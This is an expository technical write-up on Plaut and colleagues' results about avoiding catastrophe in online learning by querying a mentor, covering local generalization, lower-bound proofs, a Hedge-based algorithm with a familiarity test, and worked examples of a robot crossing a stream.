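The distance between two inputs depends on how one turns situations into numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If the spots are alike in density, location and so on, they probably carry similar risks, but the risk might rise abruptly above 3 mm.

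Suppose a biopsy is always safe, while leaving a spot alone is safe up to 3 mm but carries a 5% risk of catastrophe above that. A radiologist orders a biopsy only for spots above 3 mm. Leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone, as the radiologist would a 3 mm spot, raises the risk by 0.05. The two sizes differ by 0.1, so L must be at least 0.5. For a 3.001 mm spot, L must be at least 50, and no finite L is large enough for every spot above 3 mm.

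Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. One could, for instance, add 1 to the recorded size of every spot above 3 mm, so that 3 mm stays at 3 and 3.1 mm becomes 4.1. Any two spots on opposite sides of the 3 mm line are then more than 1 apart, so L = 0.05 is enough.

Stretching distances reduces L but can increase the bound on queries. The regret bound is proportional to L, and one term in the query bound grows with the n-th power of the largest distance between inputs. Multiplying all distances by 10 divides L by 10 and multiplies that term by 10^n.

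The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding. It only needs to compute the distance from the current input to the nearest past query that the mentor answered with the action the agent is about to take. Suppose the robot is about to wade at a depth of 0.48, and the mentor has answered "bridge" at 0.50 and "wade" at 0.41. The relevant distance is 0.07, because the closer answer doesn't support wading.

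Plaut and colleagues argue that supplying this distance is easier than constructing an encoding, since the agent only has to recognize when an input is unfamiliar. The distance need not be exact, which makes their case stronger than they make it. If the agent underestimates distances by a factor of at most 2, the bound on the loss from each mistake doubles. If it overestimates them, it is no less safe but asks the mentor more often.

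On the other hand, the existence of a suitable encoding means little, because any encoding becomes suitable if we add a coordinate that is 0 where the mentor wades and 1 where the mentor takes the bridge. Inputs on which the mentor acts differently are then at least 1 apart, and two payoffs can't differ by more than 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1 whatever the payoffs are. But an agent that could measure distances in this encoding would hardly need to learn, because whenever it was about to act differently from the mentor, the nearest relevant past query would be at least 1 away.

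The demanding requirement is therefore on the distance measure, and how demanding it is depends on the danger. An agent that has seen only shallow streams may well recognize a flooded one as unfamiliar. Recognizing that a 3.1 mm spot differs importantly from a 3 mm one is much harder, because it takes knowledge of the risks, and the agent never sees its payoffs. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Plaut also reports that in one video game, several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random.

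## Why is catastrophe unavoidable with few queries in general?

A robot can have a flawless mentor, a perfect measure of distance and payoffs that satisfy local generalization, and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it rarely asks for help. Plaut and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.1 of the ICML paper. For any algorithm whose queries are sublinear in T, the worst-case expected regret is at least of order

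L × √(T/(q + 1))

where q is the expected number of queries. "Of order" hides a constant factor that does not depend on T. The worst case is over all mentor policies and payoff functions that satisfy local generalization, and the mentor's policy can be as complicated as the adversary likes.

Suppose the agent makes √T queries. Over 10,000 rounds it makes 100 queries, and the square root in the formula is about 10. Over 100 million rounds it makes 10,000 queries, and the square root is about 100. As T grows, the agent queries in a smaller fraction of rounds and its regret grows without limit. If it instead queries in every tenth round, the square root stays close to 3.2 however large T is, so the theorem no longer implies that regret must grow.

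Corollary 4.1.1 restates this in terms of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. For any agent whose number of queries is sublinear in T, there are a mentor policy and payoff functions for which that chance goes to zero as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

In ordinary online learning, a general impossibility result has a one-line proof: the adversary tosses a coin in every round to decide which action is right, so no learner can do better than guess. Local generalization rules out this argument, because two actions must be almost equally safe wherever the mentor switches between them. If the adversary tosses a new coin for every tiny change in the input, wrong guesses do almost no harm. If it tosses only a few coins, the agent can query the mentor about each one. The proof depends on finding a number of coins between these extremes.

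### A world cut into sections

The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and nature draws each one independently from the uniform distribution. This is the mildest case of σ-smooth inputs, with σ = 1, so the difficulty does not come from an adversary who places inputs precisely. There are two actions, which can again be wading and taking the bridge. Plaut and colleagues build the payoffs as follows, for some L of at most 1:

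1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal width.
2. Toss a fair coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section.
3. Give the other action a payoff of 1 at both ends of the section, falling in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint.
4. Let the mentor take the safe action in every section.

With four sections and L = 1, the coins might make wading safe at depths from 0 to 0.25 and above 0.75, and the bridge safe from 0.25 to 0.75. The bridge's payoff is 0.95 at a depth of 0.05, falls to 0.875 at 0.125, the midpoint of the first section, and is back to 1 at 0.25.

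The wrong action always lowers the payoff by L times the distance to the nearer end of the section. Any input on which the mentor acts differently lies beyond one of those ends, so it is at least that far away. Local generalization therefore holds with constant L. Both actions have a payoff of 1 at every boundary, so the adversary can choose which action is safe in each section independently.

As a result, the mentor's answers carry very little information. If the mentor followed a threshold policy, the answer "wade" at a depth of 0.4 would mean that the mentor would also wade at every shallower depth. Here it reveals the mentor's action only in the section that contains 0.4. Even if the agent knows L, the boundaries of the sections and all the inputs in advance, it cannot infer the result of one coin toss from another. It also cannot learn from experience, because it never sees its payoffs.

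### Choosing the number of sections

Plaut and colleagues estimate the agent's regret with a short calculation. If there are many more sections than queries, nearly every input falls in a section where the agent has never asked, so the agent picks the wrong action about half the time. The cost of a wrong action is 0 at the ends of a section and L/(2f) in the middle, which makes L/(4f) on average. Over T rounds, regret is therefore about

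T × 1/2 × L/(4f) = LT/(8f)

Fewer sections make each mistake more expensive, but with too few, the agent can ask about all of them.

Using one section per round, f = T, does not make catastrophe unavoidable, because the agent makes many mistakes but each carries too little risk. The estimate is then L/8, which does not grow with T. With L = 1, the agent survives about 88% of the time. Even an agent that was wrong in every round, always at the midpoint, would survive with probability (1 − L/(2T))^T, which approaches e^(−L/2) as T grows, or about 61% for L = 1.

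At the other extreme, if there are no more sections than queries, the agent can ask the mentor the first time it reaches each section, remember the answer, and never make a mistake.

So f has to grow faster than the number of queries and more slowly than T. This is possible whenever the number of queries is sublinear in T. Plaut and colleagues meet both conditions by using the geometric mean, f = √((q + 1)T), rounded to a whole number. Substituting this f into LT/(8f) gives (L/8) × √(T/(q + 1)), which is the expression in the theorem with a constant of 1/8.

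With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, there are about 31,600 sections, each about 0.00003 wide. A wrong action adds at most 0.000016 to the risk in a round, so no single mistake matters much. But the agent makes nearly 500,000 mistakes, which add about 0.000008 each on average. Its estimated multiplicative regret is about 4, and its chance of survival is about 2%, while the mentor is certain to survive. These figures come from the paper's heuristic estimate, and the constant that Plaut and colleagues prove is much weaker.

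The table shows what happens to the same agent with other numbers of sections. It refines the estimate slightly by leaving out 1,000 sections where the agent asked the mentor.

| Sections | Sections without a query | Highest cost of a mistake | Estimated regret | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 31 | 3 × 10^(−14) |
| 31,600 | 30,600 | 0.000016 | 3.8 | 2% |
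| 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.12 | 88% |

Setting the number of sections to the geometric mean makes the limit easy to prove, but it doesn't maximize regret. By this calculation, regret is highest, at about LT/(32q), when there are about twice as many sections as queries. This suggests a lower bound of order LT/q, which is larger than the one in the theorem.

The unavoidable regret could not be much larger, because an agent can always divide the interval into q equal sections, query the mentor once in each, and reuse the answer throughout that section. By local generalization, it then loses at most L/q per round, or LT/q in total. With 1,000 queries in a million rounds, the additive regret can be up to 1,000 when L = 1, so this strategy does not protect against catastrophe.

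### From an average to a worst case

The calculation above concerns expected regret, but an expected regret of 4 does not by itself imply a low chance of survival. If half of all runs had a regret of 0 and the other half a regret of 8, the expected regret would be 4, but the agent would survive about half the time. To prove the corollary, Plaut and colleagues have to show that regret is high in nearly every run.

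Each query falls in one section, so 1,000 queries leave at least 30,600 sections without a query, no matter how the agent chooses where to ask.

The agent has no information about the coin toss in any of these sections, so the action it takes most often in each one is wrong with probability 1/2. We therefore expect this action to be wrong in about 15,300 sections. The Chernoff bound implies that a count of independent successes with expected value m falls below m/2 with probability at most e^(−m/8). Here that probability is negligible, so the most frequent action is almost certainly wrong in at least 7,650 sections.

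Mistakes near the ends of a section add little regret, so the proof counts only inputs in the middle half, where a wrong action adds at least L/(4f). In a million rounds, about 16 inputs per section should land there. Plaut and colleagues again use the Chernoff bound to count on half that many, or about 8 per section. The agent takes its majority action in at least half of those rounds. That makes about 30,000 mistakes, each adding at least 0.000008, for a total regret of about 0.24.

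The proof's regret of 0.24 is a sixteenth of the heuristic estimate, because the proof loses a factor of 2 at several steps. A regret of 0.24 still allows survival in 79% of runs. The proof also has to allow for a chance of up to 14% that too few inputs land near the midpoints. It therefore guarantees only that the average chance of survival is at most about 82%, compared with the heuristic estimate of 2%.

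The bound's constants are loose, but it still goes to zero as the horizon T grows, for any number of queries sublinear in T. With 1,000 queries and a horizon of about 260 million rounds instead of one million, the proven upper bound on the chance of survival is also about 2%.

So far the coins have been random, but the theorem is about the worst case. The coin tosses have a finite number of possible results, and each one defines a mentor policy and a payoff function. If the agent's chance of survival is 2% on average over all of them, it must be 2% or less for at least one. Mathematicians call this the probabilistic method, and it is common in proofs about learning with limited help. For example, *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes* (2026) uses a version called Yao's minimax principle to show how much a learner must lose if it can get a hint in only a few rounds.

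The algorithm is chosen first, and the adversary then chooses coin results that defeat it. A robot that always wades does perfectly if every coin makes wading safe, but no robot does well for more than a small fraction of the possible coin results. If the agent's chance of survival averages 2% over all of them, it can be 50% or higher for at most 4% of them.

An agent can't avoid catastrophe by querying rarely on average but very often in a few runs. If it averages 1,000 queries per run, it can make more than 10,000 in at most a tenth of its runs. In the rest it makes at most 10,000, which is still too few by the same argument with more sections.

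### Mentors too complicated to learn

The construction needs a mentor whose policy gets more complicated as the horizon gets longer. With f sections, the coins can produce every pattern of two actions on the f midpoints, so a policy class that contains all these mentors has a VC dimension of at least f. For a million rounds and 1,000 queries, f is about 31,600. Because f grows with the horizon T, the class that covers every horizon has infinite VC dimension. Plaut and colleagues point out that the dimension had to be infinite, because they also prove that an agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

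Theorem 4.1 therefore does not show that catastrophe is unavoidable with a fixed mentor. Suppose an operator's policy had 31,600 independent sections and the robot knew where they were. The robot could ask once in each section, which would be about 3% of the time over a million rounds and about 0.003% over a billion. The theorem holds because the adversary can choose a more complicated operator when the horizon is longer.

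With one input coordinate, the mentors in the proof are unrealistic, since nobody crosses streams by a rule that changes at random every 0.00003 units of depth. But decisions can quickly become complex when inputs have many coordinates. Fifteen yes-or-no questions about a patient have 32,768 possible sets of answers, which is more than the number of sections in the example. If a doctor's decisions followed no pattern across these sets, an agent could learn them only by asking about each one. In practice a doctor's decisions follow many patterns, and an agent that knows what kind of patterns to expect can learn them with far fewer queries. The theorem shows that the agent needs some such knowledge even if the mentor is flawless and gives similar advice for similar cases.

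The size of L also matters over any realistic horizon. If L is 0.02, as in some of the earlier stream examples, the estimated regret with 31,600 sections falls from about 4 to 0.08, and the robot survives about 92% of the time. With the more damaging choice of 2,000 sections, it survives about 54% of the time. The probability of survival still tends to zero, but when actions differ only a little in safety, the robot may have to run for a very long time before that probability gets close to zero.

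### When one mistake is fatal

Theorem 4.1 assumes local generalization but allows mentors that no agent could learn with few queries. Theorem E.2, in the appendix of the ICML paper, drops that assumption and restricts the mentor's policy to a very simple class, again with uniform inputs. The worst-case expected multiplicative regret of any algorithm with sublinear queries then goes to infinity.

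The class consists of intervals. The mentor takes one action if the input lies between two numbers *a* and *b*, and the other action otherwise. An operator might send the robot to the bridge only at depths between 0.1 and 0.2, where the stones are slippery. The VC dimension of this class is just 2, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two depths, but it can't contain the outer two of three depths without the middle one.

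The payoff is 1 if the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake is certain to be fatal. This violates local generalization as badly as possible, because two depths on opposite sides of the slippery band's edge can be arbitrarily close, yet the mentor's action for one is certain to be fatal at the other.

The proof divides the interval into about 31,600 sections, as before, and picks one at random to be the band. The bridge is safe only in the band, and wading is safe only in the other sections. The robot has a million rounds and 1,000 queries, and it may know all of this except which section is the band.

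Its queries probably won't find the special section. Each answer of "wade" rules out one section and leaves the rest equally likely, so 1,000 queries have at most a 1,000/31,600 chance, or about 3%, of finding it. About 32 of the million inputs should fall in that section, and the chance that none does is tiny.

If the robot has not found the special section, it has two options in the sections it hasn't asked about. It can wade in all of them, in which case it dies the first time the depth falls in the special one. Or it can take the bridge at some point in one of them, which is fatal unless it happens to pick the right one of at least 30,600 sections.

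With these numbers, the bounds in the proof show that the probability of catastrophe is at least 83%. They overestimate the chance that no input falls in the special section, and with the exact figure the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. This probability approaches 1 as T grows.

The proof shows that catastrophe becomes nearly certain, which is more informative than the theorem's statement about regret. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a single fatal mistake would make expected multiplicative regret infinite, so an agent could have infinite expected regret and still be very safe.

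The result also holds when mistakes are not certain to be fatal. If each mistake carries a 10% risk of death, a robot that always wades makes about 32 mistakes in a million rounds and has about a 4% chance of surviving. A lower bound on the payoffs therefore can't replace the local generalization assumption. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues cite Theorem E.2 to defend that assumption, though the theorem does not show that the link between advice and risk must take the exact form they assume.

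## How does the agent decide when to ask?

The impossibility results leave open the case in which the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class and local generalization also holds. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case (Algorithm 1 in the ICML paper). In each round, Hedge recommends an action. If the agent has no record of the mentor taking that action on a similar input, it asks the mentor. The agent also asks in randomly chosen rounds so that Hedge has something to learn from.

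With two possible actions, the algorithm works like this:

```
C ← a finite list of policies that approximates the policy class
Give every policy in C weight 1
S ← empty memory
p ← 1/√(εT)

In each round, on input x:
   With probability p:
      ask the mentor and do what the mentor shows
      multiply the weight of every policy that was wrong by e^(−η/p)
      π ← a policy that was right
   Otherwise:
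      π ← a policy drawn from C in proportion to its weight

   If S has no input within ε^(1/n) of x
   on which the mentor took the action π(x):
      ask the mentor (unless already asked) and do what the mentor shows
      add x and the mentor's action to S
   Otherwise, if the agent has not asked:
      take the action π(x)
```

Here n is the number of input coordinates, η is Hedge's learning rate, and ε^(1/n) is the familiarity threshold. If every policy in C is wrong about an input, the weights don't change. The agent doesn't need to know σ.

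Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)). The robot at the stream runs for a million rounds with a familiarity threshold of 0.0001. Its ε is also 0.0001, and its p is 0.1. It therefore makes about 100,000 random queries, plus a query each time the recommended action is unfamiliar.

### Why the past answer must match the recommendation

Local generalization limits the harm of taking an action that the mentor took on a nearby input, but not of taking one that the mentor has taken only on distant inputs.

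Suppose the operator takes the bridge at depths of 0.5 or more, and the robot has asked a thousand times about depths between 0.8 and 1, always getting the answer "bridge". Hedge then happens to pick a policy with a cutoff of 0.9, which recommends wading at 0.85. If the robot only checked whether it had asked about similar depths, it would treat a depth of 0.85 as familiar and wade into the strong current. Algorithm 1 instead looks for the nearest depth at which the operator waded, finds none within 0.35, and asks.

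If the memory holds nearby answers of both kinds, the robot can take either action without asking. This happens only near the operator's cutoff, where the two actions are almost equally safe.

### Why there are two reasons to ask

The familiarity test limits the harm of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. With L = 0.02, a mistake that passes the test adds at most 0.000002 to the robot's regret. But if the robot asked only about unfamiliar inputs, Hedge would never update its weights, and the robot could keep making the same small mistake. A million such mistakes could add up to a regret of 2, leaving the robot about 14% as likely to survive as its mentor.

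Random queries have the opposite weakness. Hedge learns from them to make few mistakes, but a single mistake in the strong current adds about 0.2 to the risk. Ten such mistakes would leave the robot with roughly an 11% chance of survival.

Hedge does not use the answers to queries about unfamiliar inputs because these inputs are not a representative sample. They are concentrated where the memory holds few examples or where Hedge recommends something unusual, so a policy's record on them can differ greatly from its overall record. The random queries avoid this bias because every round has the same chance of being included.

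The adversary also can't predict the random queries, even after watching every earlier round, because Algorithm 1 makes each decision with a fresh random draw. In *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, Di Gregorio and colleagues point out that an adversary who could anticipate a query could make all the options equally good in that round, so the learner would gain nothing by asking. At the stream, such an adversary would show a very shallow depth whenever the robot was about to ask.

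### From an infinite class to a finite list

Plaut and colleagues run Hedge on an infinite class by using a finite list, called a cover. They use a different kind of cover for each of the two classical conditions for online learning.

If the policy class has VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth, the agent uses a smooth cover. This is a list of policies such that every policy in the class disagrees with at least one policy on the list on at most a fraction ε of inputs, measured by the uniform distribution. A smooth cover with at most (41/ε)^d policies always exists. For thresholds (d = 1) and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 410,000 policies, although 5,000 evenly spaced cutoffs are enough.

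The list probably doesn't contain the mentor's exact policy, but it contains one that is close. Because the inputs are σ-smooth, that policy disagrees with the mentor with probability at most ε/σ in each round. With σ = 0.1, they disagree at most 1,000 times on average over a million rounds.

An adversary who chooses inputs freely could place all of them where the two policies disagree. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, Plaut and colleagues therefore use an adversarial cover, which is a list with at least one member that agrees with the mentor in every round, whatever the mentor's policy and the T inputs are. The list has at most (eT/d)^d members, where e is about 2.718.

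The construction of an adversarial cover, from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, uses rules that depend on the inputs seen so far. Fixed policies alone aren't enough. If there are infinitely many possible depths and only finitely many policies, there must be two depths that every policy treats alike. No policy could then match a mentor who takes the bridge at one and wades at the other.

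Each rule follows the refined version of Halving but overrules it in up to d rounds, which are fixed in advance. Refined Halving makes at most d errors on any mentor in the class, so for each mentor, the list includes a rule that overrules it in exactly the rounds where it errs and is therefore always right. The list has one rule for each way to choose at most d of the T rounds.

Suppose the operator wades at every depth except one exact depth, which gives a Littlestone dimension of 1. One rule always wades. Each of the others wades until a particular round, takes the bridge in that round, and afterwards takes it only when the same depth returns. Over a million rounds there are 1,000,001 such rules, and one of them first takes the bridge in the round when the special depth first appears.

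Covers can be far too large to use in practice. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the smooth cover may need about 10^56 policies. The bound on Hedge's mistakes depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is about 129, but the agent would have to store and update a weight for every policy.

### Eight rounds by hand

Suppose a shorter run has T = 160 and ε = 0.1. The familiarity threshold is then 0.1, and p is 1/√16 = 0.25. The cutoffs 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 form a cover. The operator's cutoff is 0.5, which is not one of them. As before, the payoff is 0.99 for the bridge and 1 − 0.02 × depth for wading.

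The table shows one way the first eight rounds could go. "Distance" is the distance to the nearest depth in memory at which the operator took the recommended action.

| Round | Depth | Random query? | Recommended action | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | No | Wade | None in memory | Robot asks, operator wades |
| 2 | 0.35 | No | Wade | 0.05 | Robot wades without asking |
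| 3 | 0.70 | No | Wade | 0.40 | Robot asks, operator takes the bridge |
| 4 | 0.66 | Yes | Bridge | 0.04 | Robot follows the operator, Hedge updates |
| 5 | 0.68 | No | Wade | 0.38 | Robot asks, operator takes the bridge |
| 6 | 0.42 | No | Wade | 0.12 | Robot asks, operator wades |
| 7 | 0.51 | No | Wade | 0.09 | Robot wades without asking, a mistake |
| 8 | 0.52 | Yes | Bridge | 0.16 | Robot follows the operator, Hedge updates |

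In round 2 the input is familiar, and the robot correctly wades. In round 3 Hedge picks the cutoff of 0.8, which gives the wrong action at a depth of 0.70, but the robot asks because wading is unfamiliar at that depth. In round 5 the robot asks even though it has an answer for a depth only 0.02 away, because that answer was "bridge".

Wading in round 7 is a mistake, because the operator would have taken the bridge. Wading at 0.51 lowers the payoff only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.9898. Local generalization guarantees in advance that the loss can't exceed 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018.

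The robot can make the same mistake again, because the remembered answer "wade" at 0.42 still supports wading at 0.51, even after the operator takes the bridge at 0.52 in round 8. Only Hedge can make the mistake rarer. With the learning rate that Plaut and colleagues use, Hedge multiplies a policy's weight by 0.84 for each error in a random query. The policies with cutoffs 0.8 and 1 were wrong in both random queries, and the one with cutoff 0.6 was wrong in one, so the chance that Hedge recommends wading at 0.51 has fallen from 50% to about 43%.

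### How many mistakes Hedge makes with few answers

*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version of Hedge that learns the policies' losses only in rounds when it queries. A query reveals the best option before the learner acts. The paper's example is a platform that must decide whether to flag each post as harmful and can send only a limited number of posts to human experts.

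In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, Hedge divides each observed loss by p, the probability of observing it. With p = 0.1, one observed error counts as ten, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten without an observation. Their pseudocode leaves out this division, but their proof relies on it.

If the list contains N policies, Hedge's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best policy on the list by at most

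(log N)/p²

The bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let D be the number of rounds in which the best policy is wrong and another policy on the list is right.

1. The standard analysis of Hedge, applied to the scaled losses, shows that if Hedge never used the answers to choose its action, its expected number of avoidable mistakes would be at most (D + (log N)/η)/(1 − η/p).
2. In a fraction p of the rounds, a random query prevents the mistake. Hedge's weights don't depend on whether the current round has a random query, so this multiplies the bound by 1 − p.
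3. If η = p², the denominator is also 1 − p. The two cancel, leaving D + (log N)/p².

Russo and colleagues use a slightly different learning rate, which affects only the constant. For the robot with a million rounds and p = 0.1, 1/p² is 100. With 410,000 policies, log N is about 12.9, so Hedge makes at most about 1,300 more mistakes than the best policy on the list.

A learner that used the same 100,000 queries only as feedback, without acting on the answers, would have regret of order T/√k, where k is the number of queries. Ignoring logarithms, that is about 3,200, compared with T²/k² = 100 for a learner that acts on the answers. Russo and colleagues prove that neither rate can be improved in general, and that acting on the answers starts to reduce regret when k is around T^(2/3), or 10,000 queries in a million rounds.

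But their lower bound uses losses for which no single option is always best. An agent with a mentor has an easier problem, because some policy on its list is right in all or nearly all rounds. Hedge can therefore use a higher learning rate. Setting η = p/2 in the first two steps gives at most 2D + 4(log N)/p mistakes. When D is small and p is 0.01, this is about 1/25 of the other bound.

In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues obtain a similar improvement with a simpler argument that works for many learning algorithms. They run an ordinary online learner but let it learn only from the randomly queried rounds. If it can make at most d mistakes in those rounds, and each mistake has probability k/T of falling in one of them, then the expected total number of mistakes is at most dT/k. With d = 1 and 100,000 queries in a million rounds, that is at most 10 mistakes. The agent then applies the familiarity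 test to whatever the learner recommends, as in the ICML paper.

These results depend on how much each answer reveals. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only the reward of the action it took. If the rewards of different actions are correlated, k queries over T rounds can reduce the worst-case regret only from order √T to order √(T − k). With 100,000 queries in a million rounds, regret falls from about 1,000 to 950. In the paper's construction, a query reveals which action is best in that round, but the answers look the same whichever action is better on average. The robot's mentor reveals much more, because one answer shows which of the 410,000 policies were right.

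*Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes* considers unreliable answers. The learner picks two options and asks which will do better, and the answer is wrong with probability δ. For N options, regret is at most of order T(log N)/(k|1 − 2δ|). Compared with perfect answers, an error rate of 10% increases the bound by 25%, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by five. The learner doesn't need to know δ, because it runs a second copy of Hedge that learns whether to follow the answers or do the opposite. An error rate of 90% is therefore no worse than one of 10%.

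This suggests that occasional slips by a mentor don't necessarily ruin learning, but it doesn't extend the guarantee of Algorithm 1 to unreliable mentors. The learner in that paper sees the losses of all options after every round and can check the answers against them. The robot never sees its payoffs, so it can't tell when an answer was wrong.

### More than two actions

VC and Littlestone dimension, as used here, apply to choices between two actions. To handle more than two, Plaut and colleagues use one-versus-rest, a standard method in which the agent runs a separate copy of Algorithm 1 for each action. Each copy learns to predict whether the mentor would take that action, such as wading, in a given situation.

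Suppose the operator wades at depths below 0.5, takes the bridge at depths from 0.5 up to 0.8, and turns back at 0.8 or more. The copies for wading and turning back each have to learn a threshold, while the copy for the bridge has to learn an interval, and the class of intervals has a VC dimension of 2. The method works if each of these yes-or-no classes is learnable.

If any copy calls for a query, the agent asks the mentor once, and the reply answers all three copies' questions. If no copy calls for a query and all of them are right, exactly one predicts "yes", and the agent takes that action. The agent can therefore act differently from the mentor only when at least one copy is wrong. With three actions, the bounds on regret and queries are at most three times as large as for a single copy.

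If two copies predict "yes", either action is acceptable, because each copy has a nearby example of the mentor taking its action. But in some rounds, every copy may predict "no" without asking. The algorithm as printed then takes an arbitrary action, which the mentor may never have taken on a similar input. The proof that each mistake does little harm does not cover this case, because it assumes that some copy predicted "yes" for the action taken.

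The agent can close this gap by asking the mentor whenever every copy predicts "no". In any such round, the copy for the mentor's action must be wrong, so the bound on the copies' mistakes also limits the number of extra queries. The algorithm in the JMLR paper avoids the problem by combining the yes-or-no predictions first and then applying the familiarity test to the resulting action.

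## Why does the guarantee hold, and how strong is it?

As the horizon T grows, Algorithm 1 makes more mistakes, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than their number grows. The total risk the agent adds therefore goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove this for two actions, a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class, and payoffs that satisfy local generalization with some constant L. The proof also requires one of the two classical conditions for online learning: either the class has VC dimension d and the inputs are σ-smooth, or the class has Littlestone dimension d and the inputs can be anything.

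Theorem 5.1 covers any ε from 1/T up to (μ_0^m/2L)^n, where n is the number of input coordinates and μ_0^m is the floor on the mentor's payoffs. Up to constant factors, it gives these bounds:

Expected additive regret: (dL/σ) × Tε^(1+1/n) × log(T + 1/ε)

Expected queries: √(T/ε) + (d/σ) × Tε × log(T + 1/ε) + D/ε

Here D is the expected n-th power of the largest distance between any two inputs in the run. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, σ no longer appears. Dividing the first bound by μ_0^m gives the bound on multiplicative regret.

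A smaller ε lowers the risk but means more queries. If ε = T^(−c), the regret bound goes to zero when c is above n/(n+1), and the query bound is sublinear when c is below 1. Theorem 5.2 uses c = 2n/(2n+1), which lies between the two:

Expected additive regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

Expected queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + D)

### Mistakes times cost

Let M be the number of rounds in which Hedge recommends a different action from the mentor's. The agent can lose payoff only in these rounds, and it avoids the loss in some of them by asking the mentor.

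When the agent acts without asking, the familiarity test and local generalization together limit its loss to L × ε^(1/n). Additive regret is therefore at most M × L × ε^(1/n).

The bound on M rests on Russo and colleagues' result that Hedge makes at most (log N)/p² more mistakes on average than the best of its N policies. Algorithm 1 sets p = 1/√(εT), so this is εT × log N. For a smooth cover, with at most (41/ε)^d policies and a best policy that is wrong in at most εT/σ rounds on average, this gives

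expected M ≤ εT × (d log(41/ε) + 1/σ)

With an adversarial cover, the bound is εT × d log(eT/d). Multiplying either bound by L × ε^(1/n) gives the regret bound in Theorem 5.1.

Russo and colleagues state their result only for an adversary who fixes all the losses in advance. Plaut and colleagues argue that it also holds when the adversary reacts to earlier rounds, because the agent decides on each random query independently of everything that has happened before.

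### Counting the queries

The agent makes pT = √(T/ε) random queries on average. It also asks about unfamiliar inputs, and these queries are harder to count.

Plaut and colleagues point out that two unfamiliar inputs can lie closer together than the familiarity threshold, so the size of the input space does not by itself limit how many there can be. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the operator at the stream has taken the bridge at a depth of 0.70. If Hedge recommends wading at 0.68, the robot finds no nearby example of wading, so it asks, and the operator takes the bridge again. If Hedge then recommends wading at 0.69, the robot asks once more. The robot can keep asking about almost the same depth as long as Hedge keeps recommending the wrong action.

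The bound on M limits how often this can happen, since each such query involves a wrong recommendation from Hedge. The remaining queries are on unfamiliar inputs where Hedge was right. Suppose two of these inputs were within the threshold of each other and the mentor took the same action on both. When the later one arrived, the memory would already have held the earlier one with the action Hedge was now recommending, so the agent would have treated the later input as familiar and not asked the mentor. So for each action, these inputs must be farther apart than the threshold.

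On a line, the number of such inputs is at most about the length of the line divided by the threshold. With n coordinates, we can draw a ball around each input with a radius of half the threshold. The balls don't overlap, and each has a volume proportional to the n-th power of the threshold, which is ε, so the number that fit is of order D/ε. This is why Plaut and colleagues write the threshold as an n-th root.

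The argument uses only the inputs that occur, so the input space can be unbounded. However, a single extreme input can make D very large, even though the agent needs only one query to handle it.

### A million crossings

Suppose the robot crosses the stream a million times, at depths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the operator follows a threshold policy. Then n, d and σ are all 1. As before, ε and the familiarity threshold are both 0.0001, and p is 0.1.

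Hedge makes at most 100 × (log 410,000 + 1), or about 1,390, wrong recommendations on average. Each adds at most 0.0001 × L to the robot's regret, so the total is at most 0.139 × L. If L is 0.02, as in the earlier examples, this is about 0.0028, and the robot is about 99.7% as likely to survive as the operator. If L is 1, the robot is about 87% as likely.

The robot makes about 100,000 random queries. It makes at most 1,390 more where Hedge is wrong about an unfamiliar depth, and at most 10,000 where Hedge is right about one. In total, it queries the mentor in about 11% of rounds.

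If the depths are less evenly spread, with σ = 0.1, the bound on wrong recommendations rises by about 65%, to about 2,290. The factor d/σ in the theorem suggests a tenfold increase because it multiplies d by 1/σ, which keeps the formula short. The proof only adds a term that depends on σ.

With a horizon of a billion rounds, the robot can make about 18,500 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.000001 × L to its regret. The bound on its total regret falls from 0.139 × L to 0.019 × L, and it makes random queries in only about 3% of rounds.

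### More coordinates

A robot that measures only depth is a simple case. The table shows how the guarantee for a million rounds changes with the number of coordinates. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the regret column shows only the factor T^(−1/(2n+1)) and is not an estimate of risk.

| Coordinates | Familiarity threshold | Rounds with a random query | Regret factor | Horizon at which random queries fall to 10% |
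|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.01 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 25% | 0.06 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 72% | 0.52 | 10^42 |

With ten coordinates, the logarithm matters too. The product T^(−1/21) × log T rises until T is about 1.3 billion and doesn't fall below 1 until T exceeds 10^41. The guarantee is still true, but it is almost uninformative about any run that could take place.

The robot would also have to ask about many unfamiliar inputs. With a threshold of 0.27, each remembered answer covers at most 0.000005 of the volume of a ten-dimensional unit cube, so covering the whole cube takes at least 200,000 answers. The theorem's bound on these queries is far above a million, so it does not limit them.

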